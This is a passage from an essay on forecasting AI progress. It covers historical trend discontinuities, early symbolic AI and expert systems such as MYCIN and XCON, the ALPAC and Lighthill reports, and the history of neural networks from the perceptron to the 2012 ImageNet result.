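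This suggests that jumps come easily where people have made little effort before. When many people have competed for years to improve one number, they have presumably taken the easy gains already. Chess ratings and the energies of particle accelerators fit this idea, since both attracted sustained effort and rose smoothly. However, Grace lists the effect of effort as a question for future work, and nuclear weapons, one of her own cases, are an exception. Armies had cared about explosives for centuries, but nuclear weapons relied on newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, so earlier effort on chemical explosives did little to prevent a jump. If the pattern holds for AI, the headline benchmarks that developers compete on should jump less than abilities nobody has been working to improve.

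Some jumps happened because a new technology had to pass a threshold before it could compete for the record. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and aeroplanes improved for sixteen years before they affected the record for Atlantic crossings. By the time they could fly the 1,600 miles or so, they were about four times as fast as a liner. Missiles caused an even larger jump, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the fastest aircraft in the record reached only 288 knots.

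Grace points out that an observer could have predicted the missile jump by noticing that rockets were improving faster than aircraft and working out when they would have the range. Extending the Atlantic record would not have helped. In such cases the forecaster needs to extend the trend of the rival technology while it is still too poor to appear in the record. This combines parts of both views, because the trend continues but the forecaster has to judge the new method separately to know which trend to follow.

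Sharp changes in a trend's rate of progress often coincided with jumps. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Sparse data may explain part of the association, because if a trend steepens and the next data point comes years later, the steepening will look like a jump. Even so, a jump is a reason to take seriously the possibility that the old rate of progress no longer holds.

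### What an early path reveals about the ceiling

The marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that a technology's performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then improved sharply, and that this happened repeatedly. They examined 23 technologies in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004) and 14 technologies in four markets in a 2005 journal article, measuring performance on the quality buyers cared about most, such as a printer's resolution. The results contradicted the single S-curve, which would have let a forecaster estimate a technology's ceiling from its first slowdown. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed, contrary to the textbook picture of a single crossing.

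A plateau is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. When progress stalls for several years, a fitted S-curve will put the ceiling just above the latest value, but in Sood and Tellis's data another step often followed a stall. Magee's S-curve for Moore's early data also put the ceiling too low.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned the finding into a forecasting model. They predict the size of the next step and the wait before it separately. Leaving out adjustments for such things as the number of rival technologies, the expected size of the next step is

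(a + J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / (b + n)

where the Js are the n steps the technology has taken so far, and a and b come from the whole set of technologies. A brand-new technology has no steps, so its forecast is a/b, the typical step elsewhere. As it builds up a history, its own average counts for more and the others' experience for less. A forecaster can use the same compromise for a new AI paradigm, starting from what earlier ones did and letting its own results take over.

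In a test on 25 technologies, with the last five years of each record hidden, the model predicted those years better than the traditional methods, including two common S-shaped curves. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, a similar rule for the density of data on hard drives, held across markets.

This is compatible with the earlier evidence that exponential trends in cost extrapolate fairly well. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, so some of the flat periods in their data may only mean that no company launched a better one, even if laboratories were making steady progress. Many small steps can also add up to a fairly smooth trend over twenty years, even though a five-year forecast may depend on whether one particular step has happened yet.

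### Whether AI belongs in the comparison

Critics of this approach say that AI is too unlike bridges and telegraph cables for their history to be informative, and that forecasters should instead study what limits AI itself. Conventional explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, and extrapolating that record would not have predicted the atomic bomb. Measurements of atomic masses were a much better guide, because physicists could use them to calculate how much energy a uranium nucleus would release if it split.

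It is good advice where such a calculation exists, but nobody has an equivalent for AI that gives a method's ceiling before people have built it. A forecaster therefore still has to start from some expectation about how often trends break, and refusing to look at past technologies only hides where that expectation came from. AI's differences from past technologies also do not show whether its progress will be smoother or more abrupt. It could be smoother than most, for example because so many people are working on the same few measures.

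A more damaging complaint is that whether a technology shows a jump depends on the measure chosen. The telegraph was a jump of two thousand years' progress in the speed of short messages across one ocean. But when AI Impacts measured telecommunications by the amount of information sent multiplied by the distance, it found no jump of even ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015. One critic of *A prior for technological discontinuities* concluded that anyone who searches enough archives can make any event look continuous, and proposed asking instead whether people outside the field had time to react. European shipbuilding may have improved gradually, but the Aztecs encountered the results suddenly.

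Sempere answered that he had not explained jumps away like this. He still counted wartime radar as one, although it went through several versions, because the versions came so fast and German submarines became much less effective. That defends his count, but choosing a measure will always be partly a matter of judgement. A forecaster should therefore choose the measure before seeing the result, and for a reason connected with the decision at hand. For example, a company choosing which model to buy may care about a benchmark score, while a government worried about being taken by surprise needs to know how long it would have to respond.

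## Symbolic AI and expert systems, 1957–1993

Early AI researchers extrapolated from demonstrations because they had no records like those of ship speeds or chip prices to extend. They had only a handful of programs, none more than a few years old, that could do things people had thought only minds could do. Researchers in the symbolic tradition did this twice, with general search programs in the 1950s and 1960s and with expert systems in the 1980s. Both kinds of program relied on hand-written rules, but researchers improved the early ones by refining the search and the later ones by adding knowledge, so they count as separate paradigms.

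### How the early programs searched

A symbolic program represents a problem as strings of symbols and applies rules that turn one string into another. In logic, the starting strings are axioms, the rules are permitted steps of inference, and the goal is the theorem to be proved. Each step offers several choices, so the possible lines of reasoning form a branching tree. The program searches the tree until a branch reaches the goal. Since it can rarely search the whole tree, its designers add heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which branches look promising.

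Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote the best-known programs of this kind. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Two years later they wrote the General Problem Solver, which picked out a difference between its current position and the goal, then looked up an operation that reduced differences of that sort. If the operation wasn't yet possible, making it possible became a sub-goal. The program solved the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river this way. Meanwhile, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved with practice, beat a former Connecticut champion.

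### Simon, Newell and Minsky look ahead

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell made four forecasts for the next ten years. Simon had presented them to operations researchers at a banquet in November 1957, so the ten-year period ended in 1967.

The first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. This came true thirty years late. According to AGIRecord, an online catalogue of AI forecasts, the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level, and no computer beat the world champion until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

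They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem. The nearest candidate in the early 1960s was a geometry program's proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. One eminent reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), pointed out that Pappus had announced the same proof around AD 300. The program's developer predicted in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not. In 1996, a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a respectable open problem in algebra.

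The forecast about music is harder to score because Simon and Newell said that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value, but did not specify which critics or how many. A computer at the University of Illinois had produced a string quartet before Simon spoke. Ten years later, most critics still considered computer music a curiosity.

The final prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs. This was false in 1967, but it contained some truth. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a British review of AI research, credited computer models with changing psychologists' attitudes and exposing theories that could not be made to work.

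Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates this claim to 1960, although it is often quoted from a 1965 book. He finds it milder in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical environments, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. Even so, Simon's forecast of what machines would be technically able to do was far too early.

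Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". By any ordinary meaning of "generation", that deadline passed in the 1990s. The most extreme forecast attributed to him comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The article is poor evidence of what Minsky believed. He denied saying it, and the article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerated the abilities of a robot that, according to one historian, could barely get down a straight corridor.

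### Whether these forecasts were typical

Forecasts often become famous because they were wrong, so the famous ones may exaggerate how optimistic the field was. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Most respondents therefore expected it by about 2022, which was still too early, but only a minority had a timetable close to Simon's.

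Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, made the best-known attempt to check AI predictions systematically. Their database held 257 published predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median of a survey. Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common, but 34 of the 95 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the late 1980s, followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. It seems unfounded, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

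Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts give the same dates, was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than whether an expert had made it. Several people, including Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 27% of predictions by AI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% among people working specifically on general AI and 47% among futurists. The groups do differ, though the numbers in each are small.

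The sample is a bigger problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains six predictions from before 1980. Their timelines were probably shorter than those of later predictions, but six is very few. People who predict AI in public also give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. A prediction could count as failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, which leaves out most long-range forecasts. The data are good evidence that a confident date for human-level AI deserves little trust, but much weaker evidence of how wrong a typical researcher was in 1965.

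### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, with the phrase "first step fallacy", which describes the reasoning behind the early optimism. The fallacy is to treat a limited early success as the first step on a continuous path that is sure to end in success. Newell, Shaw and Simon nearly stated this assumption in 1958, when they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to reach their forecasts.

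Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI research repeatedly achieved dramatic early success and then met unexpected difficulty. He asked whether researchers were moving along a continuum, where progress gets harder but remains possible, or facing a discontinuity. He compared them to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

Bar-Hillel's clearest case was translation. Programmers could easily build a mechanical dictionary that replaced words one at a time, and the first year of research produced so much progress that many thought a working system was close. Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and that the few remaining were very hard. If a project involves ten problems, and the first nine take a year each while the last takes fifty, then after nine years the team has solved 90% of the problems but done only about 15% of the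 work.

Researchers expected beginner's chess to lead to championship chess, and chess to lead to general intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck later recalled that the pioneers thought the essence of great chess playing would prove to be the core of human thought. Chess programs improved fairly smoothly to championship level, but Deep Blue could not translate a sentence, and its victory brought general intelligence little closer.

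Calling something a first-step fallacy doesn't show that further progress is impossible, since every successful technology also had a first step. A sceptic needs to identify an obstacle. For the search programs, the obstacle was that the number of possibilities grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Combinatorial explosion

If every position offers b choices, looking d moves ahead means examining b^d lines of play. A typical chess position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so counting each player's move separately, there are 810,000 lines at four moves ahead, 729 million at six, and about 656 billion at eight. Checkers is much easier to search because captures are compulsory and pieces block one another, so a program could follow some lines for up to twenty moves.

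Exponential progress in hardware produces only linear gains in how far ahead a chess program can search, because each extra move requires 30 times as much work. At the rates of hardware progress Nordhaus measured for the 1950s and 1960s, about 44% a year in logarithmic terms, gaining one move takes ln(30)/0.44, or nearly eight years. The decade that Simon and Newell allowed themselves would therefore add little more than one move. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice, can at best double the depth for the same work, so with perfect pruning the decade would add two or three.

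Heuristics were supposed to avoid the combinatorial explosion in chess by pruning the search tree. But as Dreyfus noted, every heuristic then available either discarded some good moves or left the explosion in place. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

For chess, it was enough to wait for computation to get cheaper. Forty years at Nordhaus's post-war average of 45% a year multiplies computation per dollar by about 66 million, which lets a program search five moves further ahead without pruning and ten or eleven with perfect pruning. Deep Blue also had specialised chips and a large budget. Ordinary language offered no comparable route, because a chess program can be given the legal moves and a test for checkmate, but nobody could write down the equivalent for a good translation.

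### ALPAC and Lighthill

In 1964, three American government agencies that had funded about a decade of machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to evaluate it. ALPAC (1966) compared machine with human translation and concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and that "none is in immediate prospect". According to Hutchins's retrospective, *ALPAC* (1996), the committee estimated that people took twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation, which made human translators cheaper for any document with more than twenty readers. Even when people corrected the machine output, documents took 109 days to go through the Air Force's system, whereas outside contractors could return them in as little as 65.

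The committee also printed recent output beside sentences from a famous 1954 demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University, and the ten-year-old sentences read better. Hutchins fairly objects that the 1954 system handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever text they received. That restriction also made the demonstration a bad basis for a forecast. People could learn from it how well programmers could prepare for sentences they had chosen, but almost nothing about how well a system would translate other people's sentences.

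American agencies largely stopped funding machine translation for about twenty years. ALPAC was only partly responsible, since several projects had ended before it reported. A few others continued into the 1970s. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the report, could name only a few American institutions still in the field. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, did want more basic research on language, on a fairly large scale because work with miniature models had proved deceptive.

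James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council after two months of reading and correspondence. He named the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. He also found that programs worked only when their designers had built in a great deal of detailed knowledge of the problem. One success was DENDRAL, which inferred molecular structures from laboratory measurements and relied on careful study of how particular structures affect those measurements. In 1972, scientists were still writing to him to predict all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s.

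British AI lost the confidence of its funders for almost a decade. By one account that Muehlhauser cites, the government ended support at all but two universities. Lighthill was right about the methods he reviewed, but he was also pessimistic about some of the tasks themselves. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", yet within about 25 years banks were using neural networks to read the handwritten amounts on cheques. Anyone who took his report as a verdict on what computers could ever do was also extrapolating, in this case from the limits of existing methods.

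### From search to knowledge

Lighthill had criticised AI programs for working only when they contained detailed knowledge. Researchers were already starto design programs around this limitation by choosing a narrow speciality and supplying the knowledge deliberately. An expert system stores this knowledge as if-then rules in a knowledge base, and a separate inference engine applies them.

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, had several hundred rules. One said, roughly, that if an organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory dye) and able to grow without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards. To identify an organism, it found the rules that could identify one, then tried to establish the conditions of those rules, either from other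 rules or by asking the doctor. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths x and y, it combined them as

x + y(1 − x)

so that strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. Extra evidence always increased confidence but could never push it above 1.

MYCIN's developers tested it unusually well. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* acknowledged that an earlier study of blood infections was hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the right treatments. So Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, ran a blinded comparison. Eight specialists rated the treatments that MYCIN and nine human prescribers had chosen for ten cases of meningitis. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, and those of the Stanford faculty members between 42.5% and 62.5% of the time. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty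 member was only two ratings out of eighty, effectively a tie, but matching specialists was remarkable for a program of the 1970s. The result had almost no effect on medicine, because hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care.

Expert systems were more successful in business. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) described a program that checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, added missing parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. The company had used it regularly since January 1980 and later called it XCON. Its rules usually determined the next step, so it needed little search. Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that by 1986 it was saving the company $40 million a year.

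XCON was also an outlier. By the late 1980s, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which saved it an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each. An executive who expected the next expert system to perform like XCON would have overestimated its savings by a factor of 400. Still, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

### The Fifth Generation and the limits of rules

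In 1981 Japan announced the most ambitious plan of the period, a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers. The machines would use many processors in parallel and perform logical inferences as their basic operation. Planners hoped that, with large stores of knowledge, the computers would converse in ordinary language, translate and give expert advice. The announcement alarmed other governments and companies. In response, American firms formed a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the AI funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

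By the end of the main programme in 1992, Japan had spent roughly $400 million. Its engineers had built working parallel inference machines and gained a lot of experience in parallel programming. But the computers did not converse or translate as the planners had hoped, and Japanese manufacturers showed little interest in selling them. This was partly because ordinary computers kept improving, as they had for decades. Between 1985 and 1995 they improved by about 74% a year in logarithmic terms, so a special design with a tenfold advantage in value would lose it in about three years unless it kept improving as well. The continuity view was right about hardware, and theSteady improvement of ordinary computers worked against Japan's attempt to build a new kind of machine.

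The main bottleneck was getting knowledge into the system, which faster inference did not address. Engineers interviewed specialists who often could not explain how they reached their judgements. Engineers also had to check that new rules didn't interfere with old ones. A system of 500 rules has about 125,000 pairs that might interact, and a system of 5,000 has about 12.5 million. Most pairs never interact, but someone has to find those that do. Digital also kept changing its products, so its engineers kept rewriting XCON. Expert systems had avoided the combinatorial explosion inside the computer partly by shifting the work to the people who maintained the rules, whose time, unlike computing, did not get cheaper every year.

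Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which needs only work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Adding rules about infections could not give an expert system common sense, even though rule-writing looked like grind and a manager could estimate the cost of a thousand more rules. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, gave an example in 1984. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration long before then. MYCIN did not account for the possibility that a patient might die during treatment. Researchers called such systems brittle, because they performed well within their speciality and made absurd errors just outside it.

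In the late 1980s the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and many AI companies failed, though many rule-based programs remained in use inside ordinary business software. Investors were disappointed mainly because they had expected a much larger industry. Muehlhauser found little sign that the boom involved expectations of human-level AI. The database he examined had only three individual predictions of it from 1971 to 1992, all based on extrapolations of computing power and with little connection to expert systems.

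### What a forecaster could have known in 1960 and 1982

In 1960, a forecaster who expected past trends to continue had very little AI history to extrapolate from. Extrapolating from the demonstrations led to forecasts like Simon's, while extrapolating from the hardware trend would have given a later date. The mathematician Claude Shannon, a Dartmouth participant, observed in 1963 that simulated networks had at most a few thousand nerve cells, while the brain had about ten billion (the modern figure is 86 billion). If "a few thousand" means 5,000, closing that gap at the post-war rate of hardware growth would have taken until about 1995. That date covers only the parts, however, and Shannon added that nobody would know how to connect ten billion elements even if they had them.

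A forecaster who judged symbolic search on its own terms would have asked how the computation it required grew with the difficulty of the problem. The answer was available at the time, as were Bar-Hillel's criticisms of machine translation. The forecaster could reasonably have expected strong checkers programs soon, championship chess after decades, and no good general translation from these methods at all. These forecasts are better than those from either extrapolation, but they are made with hindsight. Muehlhauser, who was impressed by Dreyfus's paper half a century later, admits he can't be sure he would have believed it at the time.

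J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 advice that people and computers should work as partners holds up well. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and said the partnership might last from 10 to 500 years. Dreyfus and ALPAC also recommended tools to assist people, for quite different reasons. Such tools would have been worth funding under either view.

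By 1982, people could extrapolate from AI's history, but their forecasts depended on which part of it they used. The recent growth of expert systems suggested that the industry would become enormous, while the longer record of narrow successes that failed to spread suggested caution. Many older researchers were cautious. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference session at which the moderator spoke of "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. He feared that excessive expectations would lead to an "AI winter", which they later did.

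Judging expert systems afresh would have led to similar advice. XCON was clearly worth money, but it depended on narrow knowledge that people had to enter by hand, so a sensible forecaster would have predicted many useful tools and no general intelligence. The burden of maintaining thousands of rules was harder to foresee because XCON had been in use for only two years. The discontinuity view has a modest advantage in 1982, since it explains why growth would stop. But the veterans' caution supports the continuity view, because the disappointments of the 1960s carried over to the next paradigm.

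### How far Dreyfus was right

Besides predicting that the search programs would fail, Dreyfus divided intelligent activities into four areas and predicted how far digital computers would get in each.

| Area | Examples | His forecast in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word dictionaries | Computers can do it | They already did |
| Simple formal problems | Checkers, basic logic | Further progress | Search succeeded |
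| Complex formal problems | Chess, go | Very limited progress | Search won at chess in 1997; neural networks with search won at go in 2016 |
| Informal problems | Translation, riddles | Out of reach for digital computers | Hand-written rules fell short; language models now do both |

Dreyfus's reasons concerned how people recognize what is relevant. A chess player notices that one part of the board looks weak before calculating anything. A reader uses context to settle what a word means, although the context consists of words whose meanings depend on one another. Dreyfus argued that a program that needs an exact definition of every term before it can start will keep returning to terms it has not yet defined. People avoid this by tolerating ambiguity and making meanings only as precise as the situation requires.

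Dreyfus's account explains very well why hand-written rules struggled with language, and McCarthy's cholera patient is the kind of failure it would lead us to expect. His argument is weaker for chess, even within the symbolic paradigm. Deep Blue won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, with little of a master's sense of where to look. Dreyfus had identified how people avoid the combinatorial explosion, but he concluded too quickly that machines would have to avoid it the same way.

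Dreyfus's reasons apply to later paradigms only if they concern rules rather than computers. Muehlhauser reads him as criticising digital computers programmed with the techniques of the time, and parts of the paper support this more charitable reading. But Dreyfus also wrote that "the digital computer by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance", and he expected that machines able to handle informal problems would be non-digital. Neural networks run on ordinary digital chips, and they learn from examples how context affects meaning, without anyone defining the terms in advance. On the literal reading, then, he was wrong to attribute a limit of one paradigm to the hardware.

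Researchers had been working on that alternative since the 1950s, when a simple learning network called the perceptron appeared. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart compared the two schools, one built on logic and the other on statistics and an idealised picture of the brain. The objection to explicit rules applied far less to the second school, whose machines did not need such rules.

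## Neural networks from the perceptron to AlphaGo

Neural networks are about as old as symbolic AI, and people have both overestimated and underestimated them more than once. In 1958 newspapers promised a thinking machine, but by 1970 most AI researchers had abandoned the approach. Enthusiasm returned in the late 1980s and faded again. Networks were still out of favour when one transformed computer vision in 2012, and a few years later another beat one of the world's best Go players. All these networks learn by adjusting connection strengths, so they count here as one paradigm.

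### The perceptron and its publicity

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron as a model of how a brain might learn to recognise things. Light sensors feed a layer of association units through fixed, randomly chosen connections. An output unit adds up the association units' signals, each multiplied by a weight, and switches on if the total passes a threshold θ:

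w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

Each x is 1 if its association unit is active and 0 otherwise. Learning changes only the weights. A later theorem guarantees that a simple correction rule will find working weights if any exist.

Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify a figure it was trained on 92% of the time and a new one 85% of the time. In the simpler public demonstration that July, an IBM computer simulating a perceptron classified squares by whether they were on the left or right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the perceptron measured similarity by how much two images overlapped on its sensors, not by their shape.

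The *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which funded the work, expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A few days later, the *Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recalls that headline and describes the machine Rosenblatt later built, a room-sized device with 400 light sensors.

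Rosenblatt's article was also bold, but more careful. He thought a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He placed speech translation one stage beyond what then seemed attainable, and he also imagined machines that would write abstracts of scientific papers. He warned against expecting practical applications in the immediate future, and said the next stage might take two years or ten. He was roughly right about the paradigm but much too hopeful about the perceptron itself. Neural networks now do all four tasks, but no perceptron of the 1958 kind ever did.

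### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert, his colleague at MIT, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Its best-known result concerns functions for which no suitable weights exist, such as exclusive-or, where an output unit should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is active. With both inputs off, the sum is zero and the unit must stay off, so θ must be at least zero. Each input alone must pass the threshold, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are active.

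Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of sensors is active. Minsky and Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit connects to every sensor. In Rosenblatt's machine, each unit could have at most 40 connections to the 400 sensors. Minsky and Papert found a similar problem with connectedness, the task of telling whether a figure is all in one piece. For some broken figures, redrawing either the left end or the right end makes the figure whole, but redrawing both leaves it broken. If no unit connects to sensors at both ends, each change must raise the perceptron's total above the threshold by itself. Both changes together raise it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as whole.

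Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output lets a network compute exclusive-or. Suppose each input feeds the output with a weight of 1, the output has a threshold of 0.5, and the hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are active, contributing −2. One active input then gives a total of 1, which exceeds the threshold, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which does not. Researchers had known since at least 1961 that networks with hidden layers could in principle represent any such function, but they lacked a good way to train these networks.

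On that question Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said somebody should find out. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert later wrote that this reading was almost inevitable because people in the field wanted universal verdicts. But he and Minsky were partly responsible, since both acknowledged that they had wanted to stop money and effort going into perceptrons. Minsky also told an interviewer that the book had stopped papers on the subject.

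Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, when the field was already shrinking. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had lost its funding in 1966 and moved to robotics. Bernard Widrow, who had built similar networks at Stanford, had turned to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons but could not raise the money for a large one, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

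His colleague David Block wrote the main published reply, arguing in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. Block also noted that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so parity was a strange test for a model of human perception. But his main argument was that multilayer networks needed more time, a common argument in struggling research programmes. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran he had often heard that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough. In 1970 Block's case looked very much like the first-step fallacy that Dreyfus had found in symbolic AI. This time the sceptics were wrong, although the missing training method did not catch on until the 1980s.

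### Backpropagation and a second disappointment

The obstacle turned out to be partly the threshold itself. When a unit is simply on or off, a small change to a weight usually changes nothing, so there is no clue about which way to adjust it. If the output instead rises smoothly from 0 to 1, every small change in a weight slightly changes the network's error, E. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out that effect for every weight, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

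w ← w − η × ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Several people found versions of this method, and the one that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986 made it famous.

Their network learned parity for four inputs after seeing each of the 16 possible patterns 2,825 times, or 45,200 presentations in all. They concluded that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that nobody could tell whether 45,200 was a good or bad result, and that such methods tend to perform worse on larger problems. But Minsky also conceded to Olazaran that "efficient" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, while by the end of the 1980s a million was not so bad.

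The most popular demonstration was NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to pronounce English text. After 50,000 training steps on a sample of 1,024 words it reached 95% accuracy, and it managed 78% on new text from the same speaker. A commercial system with hand-written rules, DECtalk, still did better. What impressed people was that NETtalk had taken a summer, while DECtalk was the product of about 15 years of research. (The engineer behind DECtalk's rules objected that the comparable part had taken three.)

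By one count, the neural network community grew from 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. An official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". A study commissioned by DARPA led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved only $33 million over 28 months. Its deputy director of research admitted that the effort was a gamble. Researchers had no theoretical proof that large networks would do well on large problems just because small ones did fairly well on small problems.

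For the next twenty years, networks with many layers, which should have given the best results, proved very hard to train. Many researchers decided that training them from random starting weights was too difficult. Other learning methods, such as support vector machines, were easier to analyse and worked well on the small datasets of the time. Researchers joked that putting "neural networks" in a title hurt a paper's chances at NIPS, a conference originally devoted largely to neural networks. Around 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network could offer no insight into how to design a vision system.

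### ImageNet, 2012

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each picture, and the usual score was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. Most programs used features that researchers had designed by hand. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network.

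| Entry | Top-five error |
|---|---|
| 2010 winner | 28.2% |
| 2011 winner | 25.8% |
| 2012 runner-up | 26.2% |
| 2012 winner, the Toronto network | 15.3% |

Extending the line from 2010 to 2011 gives an error of 23.4% for 2012. The Toronto result was three and a half years ahead of that line, or nearly five if the error was falling by a constant percentage each year. Both estimates are unreliable because they rest on only two earlier points, and both are far below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used for historical jumps. The comparison with the runner-up is more informative, because the runner-up made no progress on the previous year's winner, while Toronto cut the error by about 40% with a method that most of the field had dismissed. Error also fell faster after 2012, and the winning network reached 3.6% in 2015.

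*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto group's paper, traces its network directly to those of the 1980s. The network was still trained by backpropagation, but on a much larger scale. It learned from 1.2 million labelled images, whereas until shortly before, labelled collections had held tens of thousands. It had about 60 million adjustable weights, compared with the roughly 18,000 implied by NETtalk's layout, and took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. At the rates Nordhaus measured, computation per dollar grew about 640,000-fold between 1986 and 2006 alone.

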